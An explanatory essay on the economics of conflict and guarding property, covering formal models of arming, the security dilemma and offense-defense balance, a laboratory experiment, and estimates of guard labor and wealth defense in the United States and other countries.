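Grossman and Kim use the term *nonaggressive equilibrium* for a case in which fortifications deter everyone from buying offensive weapons. The attack-and-defense example shows how this could work, since the defender's guns cannot take anything and so act as fortifications. Suppose the defender builds 50 units of wall to protect 50 units of butter. The attacker's first gun would win about one fiftieth of that butter, or one unit, which is just what the gun costs. Later guns would win less, so the attacker has no reason to attack.

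But deterring every attack cannot be an equilibrium if the two sides choose at the same moment, because a defender who expected no attack would build no wall, and the attacker, expecting that, would attack. The attacker has to see the wall before he decides. A defender who can build first does best by spending 50 and keeping the other 50 for certain, which is more than the 44.7 he could expect if both sides chose at once.

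How much a defender spends also depends on the relative cost of walls and weapons. In this example, a defender who builds first will deter all attack only if a unit of wall costs no more than a unit of attacking force. If attacking force costs three times as much as wall, 25 units of wall protect the remaining 75. If wall costs twice as much as attacking force, full deterrence would leave the defender with 33.3, and he does slightly better with a smaller wall that sometimes fails. These thresholds apply to the example, not to Grossman and Kim's theory, which covers a whole economy.

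The defender who builds first loses nothing to attackers, but he gives up half his endowment to do so. Grossman and Kim therefore describe the relation between security and economic welfare as complex. Martin Kolmar reached a related conclusion in 2008 with a model in which defense and attack happen in sequence. According to Chowdhury and Topolyan's summary, incentives to produce remain inefficient in his model even when property becomes perfectly secure.

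### Saving when wealth attracts takers

Gonzalez's growth model has more than one period, so owners can respond to insecurity by consuming more today, which was impossible in the one-period models. In each period, many identical owners divide their output among consumption, productive investment, protection and predation. All investments wear out after one period, and owners value consumption on a logarithmic scale, so a given percentage increase is always worth the same to them.

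The table applies his formulas to owners with a discount factor, δ, of 0.8. Protection and predation are equally effective, so insecure owners keep half of what they produce and take an equal amount from others.

| | Consumed now | Invested in production | Spent on protection and predation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure property | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Insecure, m close to 0 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Insecure, m = 0.5 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
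| Insecure, m = 1 | 20% | 40% | 40% |

When m is close to 0, spending on arms barely changes the risk, so owners behave as if their property were safe and their δ were 0.4. As m rises, arms become more useful, and owners consume less and spend more on them. At m = 1, they consume the same share of output as secure owners do and put half of their savings into arms. Growth is reduced by the same amount in all three insecure cases, because productive investment is 40 percent of output in each.

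The model reconciles the two accounts of what insecurity does to an owner. It includes both the rush to consume and the shift into guarding, and the effectiveness of arms determines which dominates. Some arms are for taking, however, so the table doesn't show a purely defensive response.

Better protection normally raises welfare in this model, but Gonzalez finds that it can lower welfare when owners are patient and m is high. More secure property encourages investment, and the larger output gives people more to fight over. The extra spending on conflict can then outweigh the benefits of growth. With δ = 0.88 and m = 1, raising θ from 1.5 to 2.5 lets owners keep 71 percent of their output instead of 60, yet lowers everyone's lifetime welfare. The share of output they consume falls from 5 percent to about 1 percent. Few real economies consume so little, so the example is better evidence that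 stronger protection can lower welfare than that it often does.

People can also put their wealth into weapons and fortifications. Garfinkel and Skaperdas observe that castles and siege machines were often far more advanced than anything built for civilian use. Such investment competes with productive investment for decades, since a castle lasts much longer than a season of patrols. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also suggest that differences in security could help explain why mobile capital often moves from poor countries to rich ones, the reverse of what standard theory predicts.

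### Refusing a better technology

Insecurity can discourage innovation even when the new technology is free, because others will take part of the gains. Gonzalez adds a strategic reason. Because the productive side is at a disadvantage, an owner who becomes better at producing also gives her rival a reason to shift toward conflict.

In his model, two owners live for two periods. They first choose a technology, then divide their wealth among immediate consumption, production, protection and predation. If each has 100 units, δ is 0.9, m is 1, and a technology that raises output by 20 percent is available at no cost, his equations give the following results.

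| | Owner 1's consumption, now and later | Owner 2's consumption, now and later |
|---|---|---|
| Neither adopts | 52.6 and 23.7 | 52.6 and 23.7 |
| Only owner 1 adopts | 48.2 and 24.9 | 57.9 and 27.2 |
| Both adopt | 52.6 and 28.4 | 52.6 and 28.4 |

Owner 1 is worse off if she adopts the new technology alone, because the small gain later does not make up for what she gives up now. She invests more in production, while owner 2 invests less, arms more and takes a larger share of the combined output. If owner 2 has already adopted, owner 1 still does better by refusing. Both therefore keep the old technology, although each would prefer that both adopt the new one. Gonzalez proves that when m is 1, the two owners choose the worst technology available.

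The refusal depends on the setting. In the one-period example with β, the owner who was four times as productive had no immediate consumption to sacrifice. She consumed 83 units, much less than her rival but more than the 50 she would have had with equal skill. Strong protection can also remove the problem, since Gonzalez extends his result only to cases where protection is not too much more effective than predation.

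He finds that owners may choose inferior technologies even when m is so low that they spend almost nothing on predation. A region with few thefts and few guards may therefore be poor because people avoid producing anything worth taking, much as Kenyan farmers avoided growing tomatoes and melons.

A similar problem affects whole industries. In Gonzalez's model, where people choose between a more and a less productive sector, the more productive one attracts relatively more predators and becomes less secure. If a government builds roads or power lines for that sector, its output becomes more valuable, but predation there also increases.

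### What the models leave out

All these models assume some degree of anarchy. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's version, no court or police force has authority over the two owners, and agreements between them hold only as far as they can enforce them themselves. This assumption fits hostile states fairly well, but it fits poorly for a farmer whose village punishes thieves, even if the official courts are corrupt. The prediction that owners spend half of their resources on guns describes an extreme case, and the surrounding institutions may bring actual spending far below it. The basic models also leave out the possibility that an owner might fight now to avoid years of arming.

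The ratio formula also builds in some of the pessimism. It implies that a single gun wins everything against an unarmed rival, so mutual disarmament can never last. Hirshleifer compared it with a formula in which the chance of winning depends on the *difference* in guns:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(G₂ − G₁))),

where k measures how much each extra gun matters. An unarmed owner now has some chance of keeping her butter. If two owners have 100 units each and k is 0.01 or less, neither gains from buying a first gun when the other has none, and both can remain unarmed without any agreement. At k = 0.01, an owner who turned her whole endowment into guns would beat an unarmed rival 73 percent of the time. Peace can therefore survive even when guns give a considerable advantage, provided that a few of them don't decide everything.

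Finding out which formula fits a particular conflict requires data. Economists routinely estimate production functions, but in 2006 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no such estimates for contest success functions and proposed them as a subject for future research. Without an estimate of m for the particular conflict, the models cannot predict even roughly how an owner will respond. In the growth example, insecure owners consume three times as large a share of their output as secure owners when m is close to 0, but the same share when m is 1.

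## When does protecting one's own property become a threat to others?

Guns can be used to take property as well as protect it, so an owner who buys them only for protection still gives her neighbors a reason to arm. Jervis (1978) examined this problem among states in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. He defines the *security dilemma* as the problem that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe.

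The dilemma can arise without greed. Even if two states are both content with what they have, neither can be sure that the other is, or that the other's next government will be. Each arms in case it is wrong about the other, which gives the other more to fear.

### Walls, navies and wells

A householder can usually avoid the dilemma. Jervis points out that people can put bars on their windows, move to a safer neighborhood or stay out of dark streets without giving anyone but criminals a reason to object.

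Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also raid another country's coast, stop its trade or cut off its colonies. Between the world wars, Ramsay MacDonald told the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. Jervis accepts this as a description of British wishes but thinks it missed this problem.

Control over supplies creates a similar threat without any weapons. A country that isn't self-sufficient may try to control land and resources abroad so that supplies keep coming in wartime. Jervis counts this among the reasons for Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. Similarly, a farmer might buy the only well in a valley to secure his own water. He could then cut off his neighbors' water, so they have to plan for that even if he never does it.

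This kind of protection also tends to expand, because each new holding needs protection of its own. Arthur Balfour, a British prime minister, complained that every five years or so he found a new region that Britain had to guard to protect the gateways of India, and that the gateways kept moving further from India.

### Does defense have the advantage?

Jervis argues that two variables determine how severe the dilemma is. One is the *offense-defense balance*, meaning whether it is easier to take territory or to hold it. He divides this into questions about cost and timing.

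An arms race can die down or escalate depending on how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. Suppose each dollar takes 50 cents to offset, and one state adds $100 million to its forces. Its rival can restore its own safety with $50 million, the first state responds with $25 million, and the responses keep shrinking until the two have spent about $200 million in total. If each dollar takes $1.20 to offset, each response is larger than the last and the arms race has no natural end.

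If a state with a given army does better to attack than to wait, it has a reason to strike first when it is frightened, and it knows that its rival has the same reason. In 1914, European governments believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other side's mobilization. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favored the defender. Jervis argues that if they had known how strong the defense was, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory, giving no one a new reason to attack.

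A mistaken belief about the balance can therefore be as dangerous as the balance itself. Britain and France drew the opposite lesson from the war, so they expected defense to dominate the next one and kept a less threatening posture. This posture would have worked well if Germany had been content with its borders, but Hitler's Germany was not, and it looked for ways to break through a strong defense.

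Geography matters as well as technology. Oceans and mountains favor defenders. Russia built its railways to a broader gauge than its neighbors used, which made it harder for either side to supply an army invading the other.

A state that can survive a mistake also has less need to threaten others. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait to see whether a disturbance on the Continent was serious, since an aggressor would still have to cross the sea. Austria had strong powers on its borders and might have been in grave danger by the time an aggressor's plans were clear. So its chancellor, Metternich, claimed a right to supervise the internal politics of smaller states, a claim British leaders rejected. But Jervis warns that a state that is safe because it is stronger than everyone else can exploit them, and that its more vulnerable neighbors will arm in response.

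### Can others tell defense from attack?

The other variable is whether the means of defense differ from the means of attack. If they do, a state can become safer without making others less safe. Its neighbors can also infer its plans from what it buys. If it buys only fortifications, they can tell that it isn't preparing a conquest, and if it starts to buy offensive weapons, they have time to respond.

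Jervis concludes that an advantage for the defense can only ease the dilemma, while a clear difference between defense and attack nearly abolishes it. But the two are often hard to tell apart, and few weapons can be limited to defense as neatly as the guns Woodrow Wilson wanted for merchant ships before the United States entered the First World War. He wanted the guns only at the stern, so that the ships could shoot at a pursuer but not start a fight.

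Fortifications are not always harmless either. In 1922, Japan agreed to keep a navy only three-fifths the size of the American one, and in return the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. A fortified base would have protected American property, but it would also have made it easier for an American fleet to attack Japan. Jervis cites the later treaty that restricted defenses against ballistic missiles as another of these rare agreements. Two nuclear powers deter each other because each can retaliate, and a shield that stopped the retaliation would allow its owner to strike first. The shield still fits Grossman and Kim's definition of a fortification because it cannot take anything by itself, but it becomes a threat when its owner also has missiles.

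Peaceful states may choose offensive weapons even when they could buy purely defensive ones. Defense may cost too much where attackers have a large advantage. A state may also need to retake land it lost at the start of a war, or may have promised to attack if someone invades an ally.

### Why a moderate advantage for attackers may be the worst case

Jervis argues that states are worse off the more the offense-defense balance favors attack. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that this is true only up to a point. In their model, two equal states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. A war eliminates the loser, and the winner never has to arm again.

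If defense has a strong advantage, a few weapons are enough to deter an attack, so the states spend little to keep the peace. As attack becomes easier, deterrence requires more weapons and the states must spend more. At some point war replaces peace, and further increases in offensive advantage then make the states better off, for two reasons. Attacking first matters more and having a slightly larger army matters less, so each state arms less for the war. Wars also end sooner, because fewer attacks end in stalemate.

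These figures are invented, but they use the payoffs in the model's simplest version. Each state produces 100 units a year, and the two share a disputed resource worth 20 a year. Conquering the other state adds 50 a year, δ is 0.9, and each side has an even chance of winning a war. A short war costs the winner 10 units a year, and a long one costs 50.

| Balance and outcome | Each state's spending on arms | Expected value to each state |
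|---|---|---|
| Strong defensive advantage, peace | 10 every year | 1,000 |
| Neither side favored, armed peace | 50 every year | 600 |
| Neither side favored, long war | 50 once | 575 |
| Strong offensive advantage, short war | 20 once | 805 |

In the last row, each state keeps 80 units in the year of the war. The winner also gains a stream of income worth 1,450, and half of that is 725. Most of this value comes from the later years, when the winner has an extra territory and no army to pay for.

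Bressler and colleagues find support for their argument in the warring-states periods of Japan and China. Japan's warlords fought for more than a century, until new weapons and military organization allowed three successive leaders to conquer and hold large areas. In China, Qin Shi Huang ended some 250 years of division with a nine-year campaign. These cases show that conquest can end a long rivalry, but they provide little evidence of how often a strong offensive advantage produces a short war.

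The paper urges caution because leaders have often overestimated the power of attack. Germany in 1941 and Iraq in 1980 both expected quick victories and got years of fighting. The best outcome in the model is still peace under a strong defense, and the paper ranks voluntary federation above conquest because federation ends the arming without a war. Its measure of welfare treats each state as a single actor, so it counts deaths only as part of a state's losses.

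### Why patient rivals may fight

If winning a war frees the winner from arming later, an owner who cares more about the future has more to gain from fighting now. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show this in a two-period model. In each period, two equal owners buy guns and then either divide a disputed stock of size 2R or fight over it. Either owner can start a fight.

If the two sides fight, only a share φ of the stock remains in that period and the next. The winner takes all of it, and the loser drops out of the game, so the winner needs no guns in the second period.

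If the owners settle in the first period, each receives R. They cannot make a binding agreement about future arms, so both arm again in the second period. Each then spends φmR/2 on guns and keeps R(1 − φm/2). They arm less when war is more destructive, because the threat of fighting then has less effect on the bargaining.

If they fight, each has an even chance of getting 2φR now and 2φR later. They have already paid for their first-period guns, which therefore don't affect the choice. War is better for both when

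φ(1 + δ)R > R + δ(1 − φm/2)R,

or, after collecting the terms in φ,

φ > (1 + δ) / (1 + δ(1 + m/2)).

With δ and m both equal to 1, the threshold is 0.8, so the owners fight if war would destroy less than a fifth of the stock. Suppose R is 100 and war destroys a tenth. An owner who settles gets 100 now and 55 later, after spending 45 on guns, for a total of 155. An owner who fights has an even chance of getting 180 now and 180 later, for an expected total of 180. If war destroyed three tenths instead, settling would be worth 165 and fighting 140.

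Less patient owners fight only if war destroys less of the stock. The limit is about 14 percent at a δ of 0.5 and about 4 percent at a δ of 0.1. Less effective guns also favor settlement, because there is less future arming for war to avoid. If δ is 1 but m is only 0.5, war is worthwhile only if it destroys less than 11 percent.

The result depends heavily on the model's assumption that owners are neutral toward risk. If an owner instead values x units at √x, as in the earlier savings example, settling is worth 17.4 to her and fighting only 13.4, with the same second-period arming as before and not counting what she has already spent on guns. Fighting still has the higher average payoff, but it is worth less to her because it may leave her with nothing.

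### Why patience can also mean more arms

Patience can make rivals arm more heavily even if they never fight. Powell's *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (1993) models two states that repeatedly decide how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. Under certain conditions neither ever attacks, but both stay armed. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that Powell found that giving more weight to the future can strengthen the incentive to arm, and that Skaperdas and Constantinos Syropoulos found the same in a different setting in 1996.

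McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, show how large this effect can be. Two owners dispute a prize that returns every period, and whoever wins a fight keeps it from then on, so they arm to win all the future prizes as well as the current one. Suppose m is 1 and a fight destroys half of the first prize. Raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 increases each side's arming from about 2.4 times the value of one prize to about 4.9 times. Spending this much once is rational because the stream of prizes is worth 9.5 prizes in the first case and 19.5 in the second.

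### Why patience can support restraint

Another tradition, which began with Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), reaches the opposite conclusion. If the same parties meet repeatedly, each can threaten to punish the other for cheating, and the threat works better on someone who cares about the future.

Suppose the two owners from the previous section, who each spent half of their 100 units on guns, now receive 100 units every year. They agree to hold 10 guns each and that any cheating will end the agreement forever. Each then consumes 90 units a year instead of 50. A cheater does best by buying about 35 guns, which gives her about 121 units in the first year and 50 in every year after that. She does better to keep the agreement if her δ is at least 0.43. If δ is above two thirds, the same threat can sustain an agreement to hold no guns.

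Patience thus widens the range of agreements that the parties can sustain without a court. Michelle Garfinkel showed in 1990 that this range also grows when the parties' resources are larger on average and shrinks when those resources vary more.

### Which assumptions decide between the two views?

Whether a defeated rival can still strike back matters most. In the example just given, the cheater wins one year's butter and then faces an armed and unforgiving neighbor. Suppose instead that victory eliminates the neighbor, so no one is left to punish the cheater. Suppose also that the winner takes over the neighbor's 100 units a year and that fighting destroys nothing. An owner who cheats with 30 guns now has a three-in-four chance of getting 160 units this year and 200 in every later year. This is better than keeping the agreement at any value of δ, and the advantage grows as δ rises.

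Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that victory does not have to be that complete, as long as the loser comes out much weaker than the winner. But if a beaten rival can recover, or has friends who will take revenge, patience becomes a reason for caution again. *The Costs of Conflict* describes a similar argument by Amegashie and Runkel (2012) that the desire for revenge makes conflict less likely because it increases the future losses from fighting.

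The two views also assume different alternatives to war. Axelrod's parties can agree to reduce their arms, since each will keep to the agreement as long as the other does. Garfinkel and Skaperdas's owners can divide this period's stock but cannot make a binding promise about next period's guns. If they settle, they must pay for arms again, and fighting can be cheaper than paying indefinitely. Their second period is also the last, so no one can be punished later for arming in it.

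McBride and Skaperdas think the two results differ but do not contradict each other. They also expect patience to have an effect that the simple models leave out. Courts and other institutions that can enforce agreements are expensive and slow to build, so people who value the future have more reason to invest in them. Patience could therefore lead to war where people cannot build such institutions and to secure property where they can.

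It is hard to tell from history which case is more common. McBride and Skaperdas point out that civil wars since 1945 have lasted more than seven years on average. After several years of fighting, each side should know the other's strength well, so the usual explanation for war, that each side misjudges the other's strength, doesn't fit these wars well. The two sides could keep fighting because they hope for lasting dominance, but also for other reasons, such as that their leaders would lose their positions in a settlement. We also can't infer how patient the fighters are from the length of a war.

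### A laboratory test

McBride and Skaperdas tested the prediction with 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The computer paired them and gave each pair a prize of 100 points to share or fight over. The instructions used neutral words, so the students chose between "split" and "flip." In the first round, each student paid a 30-point fee that represented arming. If both chose to split, each ended the round with 20 points. If either chose to flip, the fight destroyed 30 points of the prize and the computer picked a winner at random. The winner ended the round with 40 points, and the loser lost 30.

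The experimenters represented patience by a 0, 50 or 75 percent chance that the game would continue to another round. Pairs who had split earned 20 points each in every further round, because they kept paying the fee. After a fight, the winner received the full 100 points in every further round and the loser received nothing.

The pair therefore lost 30 points once if they fought, but lost 60 points in fees in every later round if they kept the peace. The expected losses are equal when the chance of continuing is one third. If the chance is higher, a student who wanted the highest average payoff should flip.

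| Chance of another round | Average payoff if both split | Average payoff after a fight | Choices to flip | Pairs in which both split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Students chose to fight more than twice as often when there was a good chance of another round, regardless of the order in which they faced the three conditions. One group began with no chance of another round, another began with a 75 percent chance, and a third went through the conditions in both directions. The difference between the 50 and 75 percent conditions was statistically clear only in the first group.

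Individual behavior was less uniform. Of the 72 students, 39 chose to flip more often at both of the higher probabilities than at zero. Five never chose to flip, and three always did. Even when the game was certain to end after one round, and fighting could only lower the average payoff, students chose to flip about a quarter of the time. Since either student in a pair could start a fight, this led to fights in half of the pairs.

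The experiment is good evidence that people respond to the incentive in the model. It can't show how often real rivals face that incentive, because the rules guaranteed that the students would face it. The students could not choose how much to arm, and they made only one decision in each game, so nobody could punish a partner or build trust.

Lacomba, Lagos and van Winden (2014), in *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict*, ran an experiment in which players decided how much effort to put into producing and how much into taking. When the same players met repeatedly, they put considerably less effort into taking, because some groups stopped fighting altogether. Many of those groups had fought hard at first. To reach peace, players had to make themselves vulnerable and pass up the chance to take a defeated opponent's resources.

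## How much labor do societies devote to guarding?

In the simplest conflict model, two equal owners with no court above them spend half of their resources on guns. Economies with courts and police also devote labor to protection. *Guard Labor* (Bowles and Jayadev, 2004) estimates that guard labor made up 26 percent of the US labor force in 2002, up from 6 percent in 1890. Most of the people in that total don't guard property in the everyday sense.

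### Who counts as a guard

Bowles and Jayadev counted police officers, private guards, court and prison employees, soldiers, civilian defense employees and the makers of military equipment. They also counted supervisors, prisoners and the unemployed, including an estimate of people who had given up looking for work. They used figures from peaks of the business cycle so that unemployment caused by a recession would not inflate the count.

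| Share of US labor force | 1890 | 1929 | 1948 | 1979 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors | 0.8% | 1.4% | 9.8% | 11.7% | 15.7% |
| Unemployed | 4.2% | 3.8% | 4.7% | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| Guards, military and prisoners | 1.0% | 1.7% | 4.4% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Total | 6.0% | 6.9% | 18.9% | 23.4% | 26.1% |

Supervisors and the unemployed made up almost four fifths of the total in 2002. Police, prison officers and private security staff together made up about 2 percent of the labor force. Slightly less than half of them worked for private employers, so private guards, the closest counterpart to a farmer's watchman, were only about one worker in a hundred.

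More than half of the fourfold rise came between 1929 and 1948, when the share of supervisors grew sevenfold. A jump that large is suspicious because it coincides with a change in sources. For the years before the Second World War, Bowles and Jayadev took the number of supervisors from the census category of managers and administrators. For most later years they used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a government handbook that describes what people do in more than a thousand jobs. They report that the two sources agree closely in other years. Without supervisors and the unemployed, guard labor still grew more than fivefold, though only from 1 percent to 5.6 percent.

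Supervisors are hard to count because many jobs include some supervision. In a 1980 survey, 19.7 percent of the US labor force said they directed the work of more than one subordinate, and 15.4 percent said they could affect subordinates' pay, promotion or dismissal. Only 10.6 percent said both. Bowles and Jayadev got 11.7 percent for 1979 from the handbook, which is close to the strictest of these figures. They left out people who make locks, alarms and guns for private use because they had no data on them.

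Ten years later, in *The New York Times*, Bowles and Jayadev (2014) used a much narrower definition that dropped supervisors, prisoners and the unemployed. Their widest count under this definition, which included the armed forces and arms makers, was 5.2 million Americans doing guard labor in 2011, or a little over 3 percent of the labor force.

Even the narrow count includes people who protect something other than property. The news site Quartz questioned the 2014 figures and found that the core of the count was the government's category of "protective service occupations," which covers firefighters and animal-control officers as well as police. Private security guards were only about a third of that category. The Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington (CEPR 2024) put the number of security guards in 2022 at more than 850,000, of whom 85.6 percent worked in the private sector.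 That is about half a percent of the labor force, but the definitions differ too much to show whether private guarding has declined since 2002.

### Why supervisors and the unemployed are in the total

The broad count rests on a theory of employment. An employer can buy an hour of someone's time, but a requirement to work a certain amount harder or faster in that hour would be difficult to enforce in court. Economists call the employment contract *incomplete* for this reason. The employer therefore relies on monitoring and the threat of dismissal.

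Suppose v is what a job is worth to a worker over the years ahead, and z is what he can expect if he loses it. In Bowles and Jayadev's model, he works harder until

cost of a little more effort = resulting fall in the chance of dismissal × (v − z).

Suppose a job is worth 100 to a worker and losing it would leave him with 60. If working harder lowers his chance of dismissal by five percentage points, the extra effort gains him 0.05 × 40, or 2 units. A supervisor who notices slacking more reliably might double that reduction to ten points, which would raise the gain to 4. High unemployment could also raise the gain to 4, if jobs were so scarce that dismissal left him with only 20.

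Bowles and Jayadev count the unemployed as guard labor because the prospect of joining them makes the threat of dismissal effective, even though the unemployed don't discipline anyone themselves. They similarly count prisoners because the threat of prison deters theft only if courts send people there.

The theory does include the protection of property. Its government taxes profits to pay for police, prisons and border defense, and the owners' wealth grows at the rate

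(1 − tax rate) × profit rate − rate of loss to theft and confiscation.

If the profit rate is 10 percent, one more percentage point of tax costs the owners 0.1 percent of their wealth a year. They gain if the protection it funds cuts their yearly losses by more than that. This rule resembles Shavell's for locks and alarms, applied to owners as a class. Unemployment makes workers more obedient but also leads to more property crime, so a government that wanted the owners' wealth to grow as fast as possible would keep employment above the level that maximizes profits.

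### Differences between countries

Bowles and Jayadev, in an article quoted by Econlib (2007), put Sweden's share of guard labor at less than half the American share. In their narrow 2014 count, the American share was four times the Swedish one. The two countries have similar living standards, so a rich economy evidently doesn't need guard labor on the American scale.

Much of the gap on the broad measure comes from supervision. Supervisors made up 4.4 percent of employees in Sweden and about three times that share in the United States. The difference extends to craft workers, 39.2 percent of whom had authority over others in the United States, compared with 9.7 percent in Sweden.

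Bowles and Jayadev's main international comparison covered seventeen advanced economies in 2002. They had no figures on police and private security, so they could compare only supervisors, soldiers, prisoners and the unemployed. The comparison therefore would not show whether householders in one country hired many more watchmen than those in another.

The totals ranged from about a tenth of the labor force in Switzerland to more than a fifth in Britain and the United States. Spain and Greece also ranked near the top, largely because of unemployment. The United States had less than half their unemployment but 50 percent more supervision. This fits the theory, in which employers can use either unemployment or supervision to discipline workers, but unemployment also varies for other reasons, such as a weak economy.

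The share of guard labor was strongly associated with income inequality. Bowles and Jayadev report a correlation of 0.91 with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has it all. Their graph of this relationship shows only eight countries. Even if these were a random sample, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.98. They are also hardly independent cases, since four are English-speaking countries with high inequality and the others are the Netherlands and three Scandinavian countries. Bowles and Jayadev say that adding the remaining advanced economies doesn't change the basic result. Supervision accounts for most of the association and by itself has a correlation of 0.71 with inequality.

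Poorer countries fit the pattern less well. Namibia is one of the most unequal countries in the world, but it had the smallest share of supervisors among 27 low- and middle-income countries, at 1.8 percent. Mexico had 2.3 percent, while Estonia had 12.6 percent. One reason may be that many people in poor countries work for themselves. The mix of industries explains only part of the variation, because the share of supervisors at Zambian manufacturers was two and a half times the share at Ghanaian manufacturers in the same industries.

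The narrow count includes only protective service workers, so it doesn't require defining a supervisor. A graph from the 2014 article, which The Society Pages reproduced, compares protective service workers with inequality in 16 countries in 2000. The United States ranks first on both.

### Does inequality cause guard labor?

Bowles and Jayadev argue that people resent inequality they consider illegitimate, so those who benefit from it must spend more to enforce their claims. They concede that their correlations suggest "questions, not answers."

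Comparing places within one country removes some differences in law and history. Petach and Wilson (2024), in *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States*, compared US commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people both live and work. They define guard labor as occupations devoted to getting work out of others. By that definition, guard labor rose from 19.5 percent of the labor force in 1950 to 29.4 percent in 2017. Its share was larger where household incomes were more unequal, where fewer workers belonged to unions, and where measures of racial animosity were higher.

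Petach and Wilson also found that an increase in the share of supervisors lowered other workers' wages. The theory predicts this, because an employer who watches workers more closely can pay them less and still make them fear losing their jobs. But the finding also means that supervision may cause some of the inequality it is associated with.

Geloso and Kufenko (2017), in *Inequality and Guard Labor, or Prohibition and Guard Labor?*, propose that the enforcement of drug laws may instead drive the demand for guards. Drug dealers can't take their disputes to court, so they settle them by violence, which leads ordinary firms to hire guards. Geloso and Kufenko compared the 50 US states and the District of Columbia, using employment data for 2013 and drug enforcement spending for 2008. States that spent 1 percent more per person on enforcement had 0.42 to 0.49 percent more security guards per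 person.

They tried six measures of inequality, and only one, a Census Bureau measure based on household income, was clearly related to the number of guards. They conclude that the link between guards and inequality depends on the measure used, while the link with drug enforcement is always significant. Their tables don't support the second claim. Most of the results for guards pass only a lenient statistical test, and enforcement spending has no significant relation to the number of supervisors per inhabitant. With the Census Bureau's measure, a typical difference in inequality is associated with about 20 percent more guards, and a typical difference in enforcement with 13 to 15 percent more. Causation is also uncertain, because high crime in a state might lead to both heavy spending on drug enforcement and many private guards.

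### Is supervision productive?

Econlib objects that if supervisors only took what workers produce, any firm could profit by getting rid of them, and workers could escape by becoming their own bosses. The economic historian Douglass North also found that a large and growing part of the US economy was outside direct production, but he thought supervisors and similar workers add value by making property rights work.

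The objection leaves out part of what Bowles and Jayadev claim. In their model, supervision raises output because people work harder when watched. They call supervisors unproductive only in the older sense of making nothing themselves, and they say explicitly that such labor may be necessary. Also, not every worker can become independent, since many can't afford the equipment they would need.

Evidence from American trucking partly supports both sides. Company drivers liked to drive faster and take longer breaks than their employers wanted, and the companies paid for the fuel. Drivers who owned their trucks paid for their own fuel, so they competed successfully on routes where this conflict was greatest. In the 1980s, companies installed recorders that showed how fast a truck had gone and how long it had stood idle. Drivers in these trucks slowed down, and owner-drivers lost much of their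 market share. Self-employment was thus an alternative to supervision until monitoring became cheap.

Bowles and Jayadev make a narrower claim about waste. An employer can get the same effort by paying more and watching less. The higher wage only moves income from the employer to the worker, whereas supervision uses labor that could have produced something. Employers ignore this difference, so they rely too much on supervision.

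The size of the waste depends on how much of their time supervisors spend guarding, which the count doesn't measure. Foremen also solve technical problems and train new workers. Bowles and Jayadev found more supervisors relative to the unemployed in richer countries, which they call "something of a puzzle." They suggest that training and problem-solving may explain it. If so, a good part of what they count as guarding in rich countries is ordinary production.

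### What the totals can tell us about owners

A count of guard labor can show that societies keep many people working in protection and discipline for decades, but not whether an owner who fears losing something will guard it or consume it. An employer who hires a foreman wants more work from his staff, and would want it even if nobody threatened his factory. A government that enlarges its army is usually not responding to the risk that any particular owner faces.

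Employment statistics also omit much of the guarding owners do themselves. A labor survey would record Ranary, the vanilla grower with the shotgun, as a farmer, although he spent his nights on patrol. Bowles and Jayadev warn of a similar problem when comparing countries. An American with noisy neighbors may be more likely to call the police, while the Swiss may rely more on informal pressure, which takes time and effort but is not counted.

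The totals also don't include how much owners consumed or how secure their property was. Bowles and Jayadev's model doesn't fill this gap. It assumes that owners invest all their after-tax profits, so they can't respond to the threat of theft by spending their wealth sooner.

### Wealth defense

Very rich people may defend their property without employing anyone Bowles and Jayadev would count as a guard. In *Oligarchy* (2011), the political scientist Jeffrey Winters argues that great wealth gives its owners power but exposes them to threats. He calls their use of money and influence to keep their fortunes *wealth defense* and considers it the basic motive of oligarchs throughout history.

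How people defend wealth depends on who might take it. *Oligarchy in the U.S.A*, a magazine essay by Winters, describes medieval lords who built castles and raised private armies against peasants and one another. In a modern state such as the United States, which he calls a *civil oligarchy*, the law protects property against thieves and rivals. The rich have disarmed, and the main remaining threat to their fortunes is taxation. They defend against it by hiring lawyers, accountants and lobbyists.

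One product they buy is a *tax opinion letter*, in which a professional firm argues that a client's arrangements are legal. Winters says such a letter can cost up to $3 million and save tens or hundreds of millions in a year. A Senate investigation of the accounting firm KPMG revealed a cheaper version, priced at $350,000. Between 1997 and 2001, KPMG created paper losses for 350 clients, which cut their taxes by an average of $8.3 million each. Leaving aside penalties, even a one-in-ten chance of keeping that saving would have been worth more than twice the letter's price. The authorities discovered the scheme, and some clients sued KPMG over the taxes and penalties they then had to pay.

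Defenders of large fortunes also try to change the rules. According to Winters, as summarized in Prospect's *Democracy's terrible secret*, they hide money in structures that take years to untangle, lobby for financial privacy and place tax lawyers in government departments. This influence protects their wealth and can also shift the burden to others. Winters describes a fight over the US estate tax in which people worth $5 million to $15 million wanted a higher exemption but lost to richer families, who preferred a lower rate.

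The high fixed price of such protection favors large fortunes, as the watchman's flat fee does. Winters reports that the 400 richest Americans paid less than 17 percent of their income in income tax in 2007, while less wealthy members of the top 1 percent paid nearly 24 percent. Tax advice may not explain the whole difference, because the United States taxes capital gains at a lower rate than wages. Winters would reply that lobbyists helped keep that rate low.

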